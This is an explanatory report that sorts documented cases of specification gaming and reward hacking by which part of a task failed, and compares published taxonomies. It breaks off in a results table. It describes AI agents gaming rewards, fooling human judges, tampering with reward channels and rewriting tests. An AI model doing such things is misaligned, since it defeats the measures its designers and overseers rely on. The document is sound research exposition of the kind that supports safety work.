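# Classifying Documented Cases of Specification Gaming by Mechanism

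## What a gaming case is, and which parts of a task can fail

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task but not the intent of the person who set it. The term comes from machine learning, where a designer specifies a score and an algorithm searches for behaviour that raises it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking is fairly hard, and the arm instead learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face. Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking", and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

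Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on the intended outcome, meaning what the designer wanted, whether or not anything in the task measures it. Often nobody wrote that outcome down. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with Move 37, which proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The designers welcomed the move because they wanted to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum, but concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score might be pleased with the flipped block.

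### How a learner finds a loophole

Most documented cases come from two families of methods. In one, reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives numbers called rewards. A learning algorithm makes actions that led to high total rewards more likely, and the agent tries again. Each run from a starting position to an end is called an episode, and training can take a great many episodes. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. If the designer instead rewards a lack of visible clutter, the robot can get just as much reward by pushing things under the table.

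In artificial evolution, a computer copies a population of candidate designs, changes the copies at random and lets the better ones produce the next generation. In engineering work, the researcher usually defines "better" by writing a fitness function, which scores each candidate automatically and serves as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how one might evolve a walking robot by measuring how far each controller carries the robot before it falls, then breeding from the controllers that went farthest. Open-ended evolution has no fitness function, and digital organisms instead compete for resources such as processor time. The definition of gaming fits this kind less well because nobody has stated an objective, so the rules that determine which organisms reproduce have to stand in for one.

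Both procedures use only the score, not the designer's intention, so when a loophole is easier to reach than the intended solution, the search will tend to settle on the loophole. A better algorithm does not help and may make this worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm can miss an intricate loophole and so end up closer to what the designer intended.

### The parts of a task

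"The objective" sounds like a single thing, but a training task has several parts, and programmers often write them separately. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, present an open-source library for building reinforcement learning tasks. One way to define a task in it is to write five functions:

- one that produces the starting state;
- one that determines what the agent observes in a given state;
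- one that computes the next state from the current state and an action;
- one that computes the reward for that change of state, R(s, a, s′), where s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state;
- one that decides whether a state ends the episode.

The library also lets the designer cap the number of steps. Towers and colleagues distinguish this cap from the last function on the list. An episode *terminates* when it reaches a certain state, such as success or failure, and is *truncated* when time runs out, although it could have gone on.

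A slightly different division is more useful for sorting gaming cases. The environment is everything that determines what happens after an action, such as a physics engine, the code of a video game, or a learned world model (a neural network that replaces a simulator by predicting what would happen next). The specified reward is the rule, as designed, for how much reward each outcome earns. The termination rule, including any time limit, determines when an episode ends and what counts at that point.

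The remaining part, the evaluator, has no function of its own in Gymnasium. It is whatever observes the behaviour and produces the measured reward, the number that the learner receives. In a small simulation the reward function can read the state directly, so little can go wrong between the rule and the number. A physical robot needs a sensor, a program that writes code needs a test suite, and a chatbot needs human raters or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models an agent that sees an observed reward, which sensor errors or software bugs may have pushed away from the true one. Such an agent may prefer a state in which a broken sensor reports the maximum, even though the true reward there is small.

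Each part can fail while the others work, which gives four kinds of fault:

- In a reward fault, the specified reward, correctly measured in a correctly working environment, pays for unintended behaviour.
- In an environment fault, the environment permits something its designer meant to be impossible, through a bug or a missing constraint.
- In an evaluator fault, the measured reward differs from what the specified reward would give for what really happened.
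- In a termination fault, unintended behaviour pays because of when the episode ends or fails to end.

The repair test classifies a case by the single part of the task that would have to change for the behaviour to stop earning reward. With the Lego blocks, the physics and the height reading were correct and the episode length was irrelevant. The reward rule has to change, so the flipped block is a reward fault. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions to the rule, that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Other researchers classify cases differently, and some cases are harder to assign to a single part.

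### Failures that are not gaming

Many trained systems do the wrong thing without gaming anything. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* includes a quiz by Krakovna that sorts failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system is acting competently towards a goal. The workbook accompanies Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks).

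| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralisation | No | No |

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that the system learned from correct feedback. In capability misgeneralisation, the system acts incompetently in a new setting, although its skills worked in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it received positive reward for each correct visit and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always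 took a wrong order. The agent followed that too, steering skilfully round the obstacles and accumulating negative reward, although it could observe its rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Neither failure is gaming, because a gaming agent does well on the reward as measured, and following the anti-expert earned less than random movement usually would. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler example of a failure that isn't gaming. An agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level because reaching the end and collecting the coin nearly always went together during training.

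In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, short training episodes caused a failure that was not a termination fault. The agent moved about a grid, gaining 1 point for each apple and losing 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields gave protection but no points. The researchers trained one version on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It did so because training had included almost no situations without monsters. Shields earned no points in training or testing, so there was no loophole to close. Training on episodes of 100 steps was enough to produce nearly the same behaviour as training on 200.

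The quiz's first question should be read broadly. Shah and colleagues note that the training data for many reinforcement learning algorithms consists of records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A badly chosen reward makes those records incorrect, and on a fair reading so does a physics engine that produces an impossible next state. Faults in the environment therefore count as gaming along with faults in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues likewise include the choice of training environment in the task specification.

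In one of the quiz's practice cases, an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert baits an enemy into following it off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life and repeats the trick forever. This is gaming, because the points were available in training and the agent is good at getting them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, is harder to classify. When asked how to break into a neighbour's house, it gave detailed directions, although OpenAI wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues list the model as an example of goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so answers like this one may have scored well, which would make it gaming. Settling the question requires knowing what the raters rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the two failures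 can also occur together, when a designer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

The table has no row for incorrect data combined with incompetence. Such failures must be common, since researchers often give a bad reward to an agent that never learns much. But these failures produce nothing striking to report, and a faulty task can go unnoticed until a learner is good enough to exploit it.

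### Three collections of cases

The published record of gaming comes largely from three collections, each compiled differently. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The organisers wanted surprises in general, and two of their four headings cover results that exceeded expectations or resembled something in biology, most of which are not gaming.

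Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a crowd-sourced spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*. It began in April 2018 with 30 cases from earlier lists, and anyone can propose another through a public form. Krakovna checks that each one fits the definition and is not just a curiosity. By April 2020 there were around 60, and a copy saved in April 2024 has 62. Each entry gives a short description and credits a source. The sources are uneven, and include journal articles, a tweet about a Roomba and a comment on the forum Hacker News. The 2024 copy has very little on large language models because its newest case dates from 2021.

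Dharna and colleagues wrote *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to the evolution paper, and it covers machine learning more widely, including language models. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the scientists involved. The rest come from interviews and publications, sometimes with details added in correspondence. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, in favour of behaviour that appeared while people were trying to do something else. Again, some of the anecdotes, such as Move 37, are not gaming.

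The three collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases twice. Fourteen of the 62 spreadsheet entries trace back to Lehman and colleagues, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-authored the 2026 paper. All three collections also depend on what people found worth telling, so dull faults that were quickly fixed had little chance of being included.

### A corridor with nothing wrong

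The four parts are easier to see in an invented task small enough to check by hand. A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts in cell 1 with a parcel and must deliver it to cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and walls block it at both ends. The reward is 10 for delivery and 0 for everything else. A sensor in cell 5 registers the parcel when, and only when, it arrives. The episode ends on delivery or after 40 steps, whichever comes first.

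The direct route runs through cells 2, 3 and 4 to cell 5. It takes four steps and earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. A robot that paces between cells 1 and 2 until time runs out earns 0. No behaviour can earn more than 10, because only delivery earns a reward and the first delivery ends the episode.

A robot that backs into cell 0 before setting off, though, needs six steps and still earns the same total of 10. Reinforcement learning usually breaks such ties with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the direct delivery is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at the start and the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90, so the four-step route is better than any other.

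That result depends on every part of the task. The robot cannot skip cells, only delivery earns a reward, the sensor records only what happened, and the episode ends before the robot can collect a second reward of 10. A designer could get any one of these wrong even if the others are correct.

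## The published schemes for sorting cases

The division into four faults is one of several ways to sort gaming cases. Some researchers sort them by where in the task the fault was, others by what the learner did, how the score diverged from the goal, or what would repair the task. Two researchers can therefore agree on everything that happened in a case and still label it differently.

### Where the fault lay

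Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list six sources of reward hacking. They argue that bad objectives have general causes, which researchers can study, in answer to the possible objection that the cases have little in common and each shows only that some designer chose a bad objective. Many of their examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- Partially observed goals: the robot's task is to make the office clean, but it can check this only through imperfect senses. If the designer rewards it for seeing few messes, it can close its eyes.
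- Complicated systems: complex programs have more bugs, and in the same way a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have a workable hack. In Super Mario, for instance, a player can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game.
- Abstract rewards: some rewards depend on concepts that a neural network has to learn, and carefully constructed inputs can make such a network badly wrong.
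- Goodhart's law: a measure tracks the goal until someone optimises it hard. Clean offices may normally go with heavy use of bleach, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain.
- Feedback loops: part of the objective reinforces itself. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks, and a brief burst of popularity can turn into permanent dominance.
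- Environmental embedding: something physical has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough reach could alter it. An agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. Researchers often call this wireheading.

A case can have more than one of these causes, and Amodei and colleagues call feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law. The bleach and advertisement cases are reward faults because the rule rewarded the wrong thing and nothing else failed. Abstract rewards and environmental embedding mostly produce evaluator faults. The robot that closed its eyes could have either fault. If the designer's rule was "few messes seen", the rule is wrong, but if it was "few messes" and the camera was only meant to measure them, the evaluator is wrong. "Complicated systems" doesn't identify the faulty part of the task, since a bug can be in the physics or the scoring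 code.

Some of the remedies that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests are aimed at particular causes. Training the reward function in advance and then freezing it would help where the agent can influence its own reward, as in feedback loops and environmental embedding, but the reward function could no longer learn. Capping the reward would prevent strategies that rarely work but earn enormous rewards, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

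A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect, because the objective ignores the vase, and reserve "reward hacking" for objectives that allow some easy trick. In the four-fault division, the vase case is another reward fault.

Lehman and colleagues use a simpler scheme, with two headings for gaming. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases in which the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenters thought it did. "Unintended debugging" covers cases in which evolution found and exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware. Simulators never match the physical world exactly, and evolution can amplify a small error in the simulated physics until the whole solution depends on it. The word "debugging" reflects a benefit to the researcher, who learns where the bug is.

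Neither heading is meant for evaluator faults. In one of the anecdotes, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that program and its peers. Lehman and colleagues put this under misspecified fitness functions, but the rule of rewarding output close to the correct answers was reasonable. The fault was in the evaluator, the code that applied the rule.

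The DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues has a longer list of causes, two of which concern the reward rule. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are given for progress towards the goal, and a badly designed one can make some other behaviour earn more reward than finishing the task. Designers also leave conditions out of their description of the outcome, as in the Lego task. A third cause is a learned reward model that is wrong, either because people gave it misleading feedback or because it generalises poorly.

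The post then discusses simulator bugs, such as one that let a simulated robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. Krakovna and colleagues think these cases are relevant to the real world because the underlying problem is a false assumption that the agent can exploit. For example, the designer of a traffic system might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

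The last cause on the list is reward tampering, which becomes possible when the agent's actions can affect the specification itself. The traffic system could earn high reward by satisfying its users with good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The list has no place for termination rules, but otherwise it matches the four faults more closely than any other scheme here.

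### What the learner did

An earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), also distinguishes gaming from tampering. It proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback and then using the model to train an agent, and it describes two ways this can go wrong. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a misspecification in the reward function, like a student who pads an essay because the grading program gives long essays higher marks. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, like a student who breaks into the gradebook.

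Leike and colleagues name four things an agent might interfere with:

- the feedback that trains the reward model;
- the observations that the model uses to determine the current reward;
- the code that implements the model;
- the machine register that holds the reward signal.

Evaluator faults fall on both sides of this line, so it differs from the line between reward faults and evaluator faults. A reward model is an evaluator, and it can be wrong even when no one has altered it. For example, an agent might arrange its surroundings so that the model receives misleading input and badly misjudges it. Leike and colleagues count that as gaming, but not cases where the agent alters the evaluator itself.

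Leike and colleagues separate gaming from tampering because the two may need different repairs. To prevent gaming, the designer needs a more accurate reward model. Accuracy doesn't help against tampering, which requires the designer to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback. They think better reward models could solve gaming in principle, but they call the uncertainty about whether this works in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They are less sure that tampering will be a practical problem. Their example is the possibility of reprogramming the score from inside Super Mario World, and they describe the existing examples as somewhat contrived.

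Victoria Krakovna, commenting on the public list of cases, used the same two terms but defined them differently. She uses "gaming" for cases where someone designed the reward function incorrectly, and "tampering" for cases where someone implemented it incorrectly or where the reward function is embedded in the environment. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly, which Krakovna calls gaming because the score was badly defined. She calls it tampering when an agent playing Q\*bert found a bug that makes the platforms blink and yields millions of points. The tampering label is doubtful under the 2018 definition, since the agent only moved around the game and altered none of its code.

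Krakovna's version sorts cases by the designer's mistake rather than the agent's conduct. This is often easier, because nobody has to decide what counts as interference. But it puts a harmless video game glitch in the same category as an agent that takes over its own reward. Krakovna saw this problem and wrote that control of the reward channel seemed qualitatively different from exploiting bugs. At the time, Krakovna knew of no real case of such control.

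Schemes for language models now treat tampering as routine. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists rewriting tests among the typical patterns for coding agents, although it labels as "environment-level" what this report would usually class as an evaluator fault. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats "specification gaming" and tampering as two of six categories of reward hacking.

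### How the score came apart from the goal

Everitt and colleagues deliberately merge what other researchers separate. They begin with four examples:

- the boat that circled the lagoon;
- a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor;
- an agent that hijacks its reward channel;
- an agent that learns what its supervisor wants by watching, and systematically misreads one of the supervisor's actions.

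They call all four reward corruption. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) and a corruption function Cₛ, and the agent observes Cₛ(R(s)). In the shower, Cₛ returns 1 regardless of the true reward. In an uncorrupted state, it returns the true reward.

"True reward" here means what the designers wanted, so the boat's score counts as corrupt even though the game added up the points correctly under its rules. The model has only a true reward and an observed one, with no separate specified reward, so it cannot distinguish a badly specified reward from a badly measured one. It also takes the rule that determines the next state as given. A physics bug could still show up as a state whose observed reward is too high, but the model would not identify the physics as the cause.

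The merger suits their purpose, which was to find out whether an agent could learn to do what its designers want despite false rewards. They prove that without further assumptions it can't. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any world can be paired with a mirror world in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, and to t over t steps, so the better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other.

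So if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot in the shower can't tell whether the false reward is the one from the shower or the one for baking cakes. Likewise, someone classifying a case can't tell from the rewards alone whether anything is wrong, let alone which part of the task failed.

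*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal when someone selects for high values of the proxy. The scheme covers public policy and education as well as machine learning. It expands on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with height and basketball.

In the regressional variant, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 10 points above the mean on M will, on average, be only 5 points above the mean on G. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

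In the extremal variant, selection pushes M into a range where the relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons the relationship can fail. The designer's model of it may have been too simple, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's range.

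In the causal variant, someone raises the measure M by some means other than raising the goal G. Good basketball players tend to be tall, so selecting good players is a way to find tall people, but someone who takes up basketball to become taller won't grow by getting better at it. Similarly, a teacher who alters grades changes the measure of learning without affecting how much the students learned.

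The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals, such as a player who lies about his height. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law described.

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant. Krakovna later found a place for one in an attempt to match the variants to failures of AI systems. This scheme looks at successive versions of the objective and asks between which two of them something went wrong:

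| Where the versions differ | Type of problem | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Between what the designer wants and the best reward function the chosen formalism can express | The formalism is too limited | Regressional |
| Between that best reward function and the one the designer states | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Between the stated reward function and the code that runs | Tampering | Causal |

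The boat race falls in the middle row. Following the track is a local maximum of the score, so small changes to the route lower the score. Circling in the lagoon is the global maximum, and the agent found it. Krakovna's example of tampering is a small test task in which the agent should deliver diamonds but can change the reward function so that it rewards rocks. This raises the measured reward without increasing the number of diamonds delivered. Krakovna could not find a row for the adversarial variant, because an adversary can exploit a mismatch anywhere. Krakovna was also unsure about the border between the regressional and extremal variants.

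This scheme is too coarse in one place for sorting documented cases. "Extremal" covers the boat, the Lego block and probably most other reward faults, and knowing that a failure was extremal doesn't tell the designer which line of the reward to rewrite. It does suggest remedies that change the learner rather than the task. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that the option is far from anything familiar. Everitt and colleagues similarly study agents that choose partly at random, which makes them optimise the observed reward less strongly.

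### What would repair it

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two categories and match each with a repair. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, so the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but misses the underlying goal. Designers usually fix this by changing what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent uses a glitch or an omission to get round the challenge. Designers usually have to fix the bug or enforce a constraint that nobody had written down.

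Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between reward and environment cases "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment's constraints define the task together. They classify borderline cases by what the researchers did in response. In one case, agents trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's own fairly competent AI then took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues classify this case under the environment because the researchers changed how the edge of the area worked. They say it would have gone under the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

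This rule is easy to apply when the repair is on record, but it makes the category depend on a choice made after the behaviour occurred. A different team with the same agents and exploit could have chosen a different repair, which would have put the case in the other category. The repair test has the same problem whenever more than one change would have stopped the behaviour from being rewarded.

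The two categories also have no separate place for failures of the evaluator. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it was holding the object. The researchers repaired this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Dharna and colleagues treat the case as a flawed reward signal, but the repair did not change what the judges were supposed to reward or where the hand could move. If cases are classified by how they were repaired, this one belongs in a third category. The collection also puts cases involving foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, in a separate section, regardless of which part of the task failed.

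### The schemes side by side

The table matches each scheme's categories to the four faults. "None" means the scheme has no category for that fault, although a classifier could usually force such a case into one of the scheme's other categories.

| Scheme | Reward fault | Environment fault | Evaluator fault | Termination fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Goodhart's law; feedback loops; sometimes partially observed goals | Complicated systems | Partially observed goals; abstract rewards; environmental embedding; sometimes complicated systems | None |
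| Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness functions | Unintended debugging | None; the deleted answer files went under misspecified fitness functions | None |
| Everitt and colleagues | Reward corruption | None | Reward corruption | None |
| Leike and colleagues | Reward gaming | None | Gaming if the agent fools the evaluator; tampering if it alters the evaluator | None |
| Krakovna's design and implementation errors | Design error | Implementation error | Implementation error | None |
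| Krakovna and colleagues | Bad shaping rewards; incomplete description of the outcome | False assumptions, including simulator bugs | Inaccurate reward model; tampering | None |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, as Krakovna applies them | Extremal; sometimes regressional | Causal, if the bug is in the running code | Causal | None |
| Dharna and colleagues | Flawed reward signal | Insufficiently constrained environment | None; the hovering hand went under flawed reward signal | None; one case went under environment |

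Most of the schemes recognise that a designer can ask for the wrong thing. They disagree most about whether evaluators belong with the reward, the implementation, or both. Their agreement is also less impressive than it looks from the eight rows, because the authors overlap. Krakovna contributed to five of the eight, and Leike and Everitt both co-authored the DeepMind post.

None of the schemes has a category for termination rules. The closest example is a case in Dharna and colleagues, in which a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk. Researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot's torso dropped too low, and the robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips. The collection lists this as a weakness of the environment.

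The mathematics of reinforcement learning may partly explain the gap. Theorists commonly represent a finished episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward. The rule for ending an episode then becomes part of the environment's rule for what happens next. The model of Everitt and colleagues, for instance, has no separate entry for it. Programmers more often keep the ending rule separate, as in the Gymnasium library.

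*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does cover episode endings, in a table of common problems for programmers. The table gives "terminal bug" its own row, alongside reward hacking and simulator bugs. The symptom is that the learner's predictions of future reward go badly wrong near the end of an episode. The recommended check is that the program applies its terminal masks, which set predicted future reward to zero once an episode is over. A terminal bug is an error in the learner's calculations, so it can occur even when the task is sound and no unintended behaviour earns reward.

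## Faults in the reward

In a reward fault, the environment works as its designer intended and the evaluator reports the right number, but the rule rewards the wrong thing. An analyst can check for this by listing what happened in the episode, confirming that none of it was supposed to be impossible, and applying the rule as designed. If the total matches what the learner received, and the behaviour was not advantageous merely because of when the episode ended, the rule is at fault. An evolved program that passed a set of sorting tests by returning an empty list does not qualify if the rule was "sort the numbers", because the tests reported a success that never happened.

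Reward faults take at least three forms. A rule can let an agent collect the same bonus repeatedly, measure a poor proxy for the goal, or omit a condition that its designer took for granted. These forms overlap but need different fixes.

### Repeatable bonuses

The best-known reward fault comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well an agent raced.

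The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit each one as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had no lagoon. They conclude that a designer can't judge a reward function without considering the whole environment. That is good advice, but it doesn't make this an environment fault. The reappearing targets were part of the game, and nothing happened that its makers had meant to prevent. The mistake was to treat points for hitting targets as a measure of racing. Agents in StarCraft II exploited a similar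 rule by letting enemy shields recharge to earn points for damaging them again.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) reduces the boat race to a small grid. The agent should travel clockwise round a ring of eight cells, four of which contain arrows. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow. A lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, which is the same rate, so the agent can earn as much by moving back and forth as by completing laps.

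A repeatable bonus can do more damage than that. In the six-cell corridor, the robot starts in cell 1, earns 10 points for delivering its parcel to cell 5, and has at most 40 steps. Suppose the designer adds 1 point for each entry into cell 3 to encourage progress. Direct delivery enters cell 3 once and scores 10 + 1 = 11.

The robot can score much higher by shuttling between cells 2 and 3. It enters cell 3 at every even step from 2 to 38, 19 times in all. It then moves to cell 4 at step 39 and delivers at step 40, for a total of 19 + 10 = 29. Even a robot that shuttles until time runs out and never delivers the parcel scores 20, nearly twice as much as direct delivery.

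Whether a learner shuttles depends partly on its discount factor γ, so the same faulty rule can look harmless with one learner and fail badly with another. One more trip back to cell 3 gains 1 point but delays the delivery by two steps, which reduces the delivery's value by 10(1 − γ²). The trip is worthwhile only if γ² is greater than 0.9, or γ is above about 0.949. With γ = 0.9, direct delivery is worth 8.19 at the start and the full shuttle only about 4.81. With γ = 0.99, the value that Leike and colleagues used for their gridworld agents, direct delivery is worth about 10.69 and the shuttle about 22.55.

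### Poor stand-ins

Designers often reward something other than the goal because agents reach the goal too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must descend through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back out. Agents almost never do this, so a reward for it alone would rarely give them any feedback. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which presents software for training agents on the game, includes a task that rewards increases in the in-game score instead. Early in the game, that score depends mainly on killing monsters and descending to new levels.

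*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions, with median score as the tie-breaker. No agent came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. Some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top level of the dungeon. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably caused many to starve, since food runs out quickly for a character that doesn't explore. The organisers concluded that many teams had sacrificed progress deeper into the dungeon for higher scores.

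The score is a reasonable measure of play overall. A sample of 20,000 human games that ended in ascension averaged 6.98 million points. But the winning entry's median was 5,300, and at that level a player can gain points without getting closer to the amulet. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might count achievements along the way.

The top three entries in the competition were hand-written programs, and the best entry that used a neural network followed hand-written rules when choosing between fighting, eating and exploring. Dharna and colleagues write that high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters, which is misleading for these entries because the people who wrote the programs did much of the gaming. The scoring rule was still at fault, but the episode is weaker evidence about learning algorithms than the boat race is.

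Some of the camping may not have been gaming. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended rapidly. Gaining strength before a dangerous descent is a reasonable plan. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found two groups among the program's games: one in which it descended quickly, reaching as far as level 11, and another in which it spent a very large number of turns on level 1 and did not go deeper before the game ended. Only the second group looks like a failure to do what the organisers wanted.

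The flipped Lego block is a simpler example, in which the reward used the height of the red block's bottom face as a measure of stacking. If both blocks have height h, ignoring the studs, that face is at height h whether the red block is on top of the blue one or upside down on the table. Both positions earn the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning to stack, which was the harder movement.

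### Missing conditions

A rule can measure the right kind of thing and still leave out a condition. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that controlled the forces at their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims wanted the creatures to move across land, so the fitness function measured their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

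Simulated creatures rewarded for speed became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. Speed was a sensible measure, and the simulated gravity worked correctly, but the reward did not require the creatures to move by their own effort rather than by using the potential energy of their starting position.

Height increased the reward because a taller tower moves farther when it falls. When a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages about 0.5 metres per second without taking a step. A tower twice as tall would average about twice that speed.

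Sims repaired the rule by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation before any movement counted. This removed most of the reward for falling. A longer lifetime would also have reduced that reward, but not eliminated it, because the fall happens only once and its effect on the average shrinks with time. Peter Krcah later had trouble with tall bodies when evolving creatures to jump.

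### How faults behave as learners improve

Cases like these show that reward faults happen, but not what makes them worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by creating faults on purpose in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during the COVID pandemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task, they chose a "true" reward to represent the intended outcome, trained agents on faulty versions of it, called proxies, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

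Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

- In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. If a city cares about commuting time and about emissions from acceleration, the proxy might penalise acceleration too little.
- In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
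- In a scope error, the proxy measures only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

They trained neural networks of different sizes on nine proxies. The table shows whether larger networks did worse on the true reward and whether the decline included a sudden change in behaviour.

| Task | What the proxy did | Error | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
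|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
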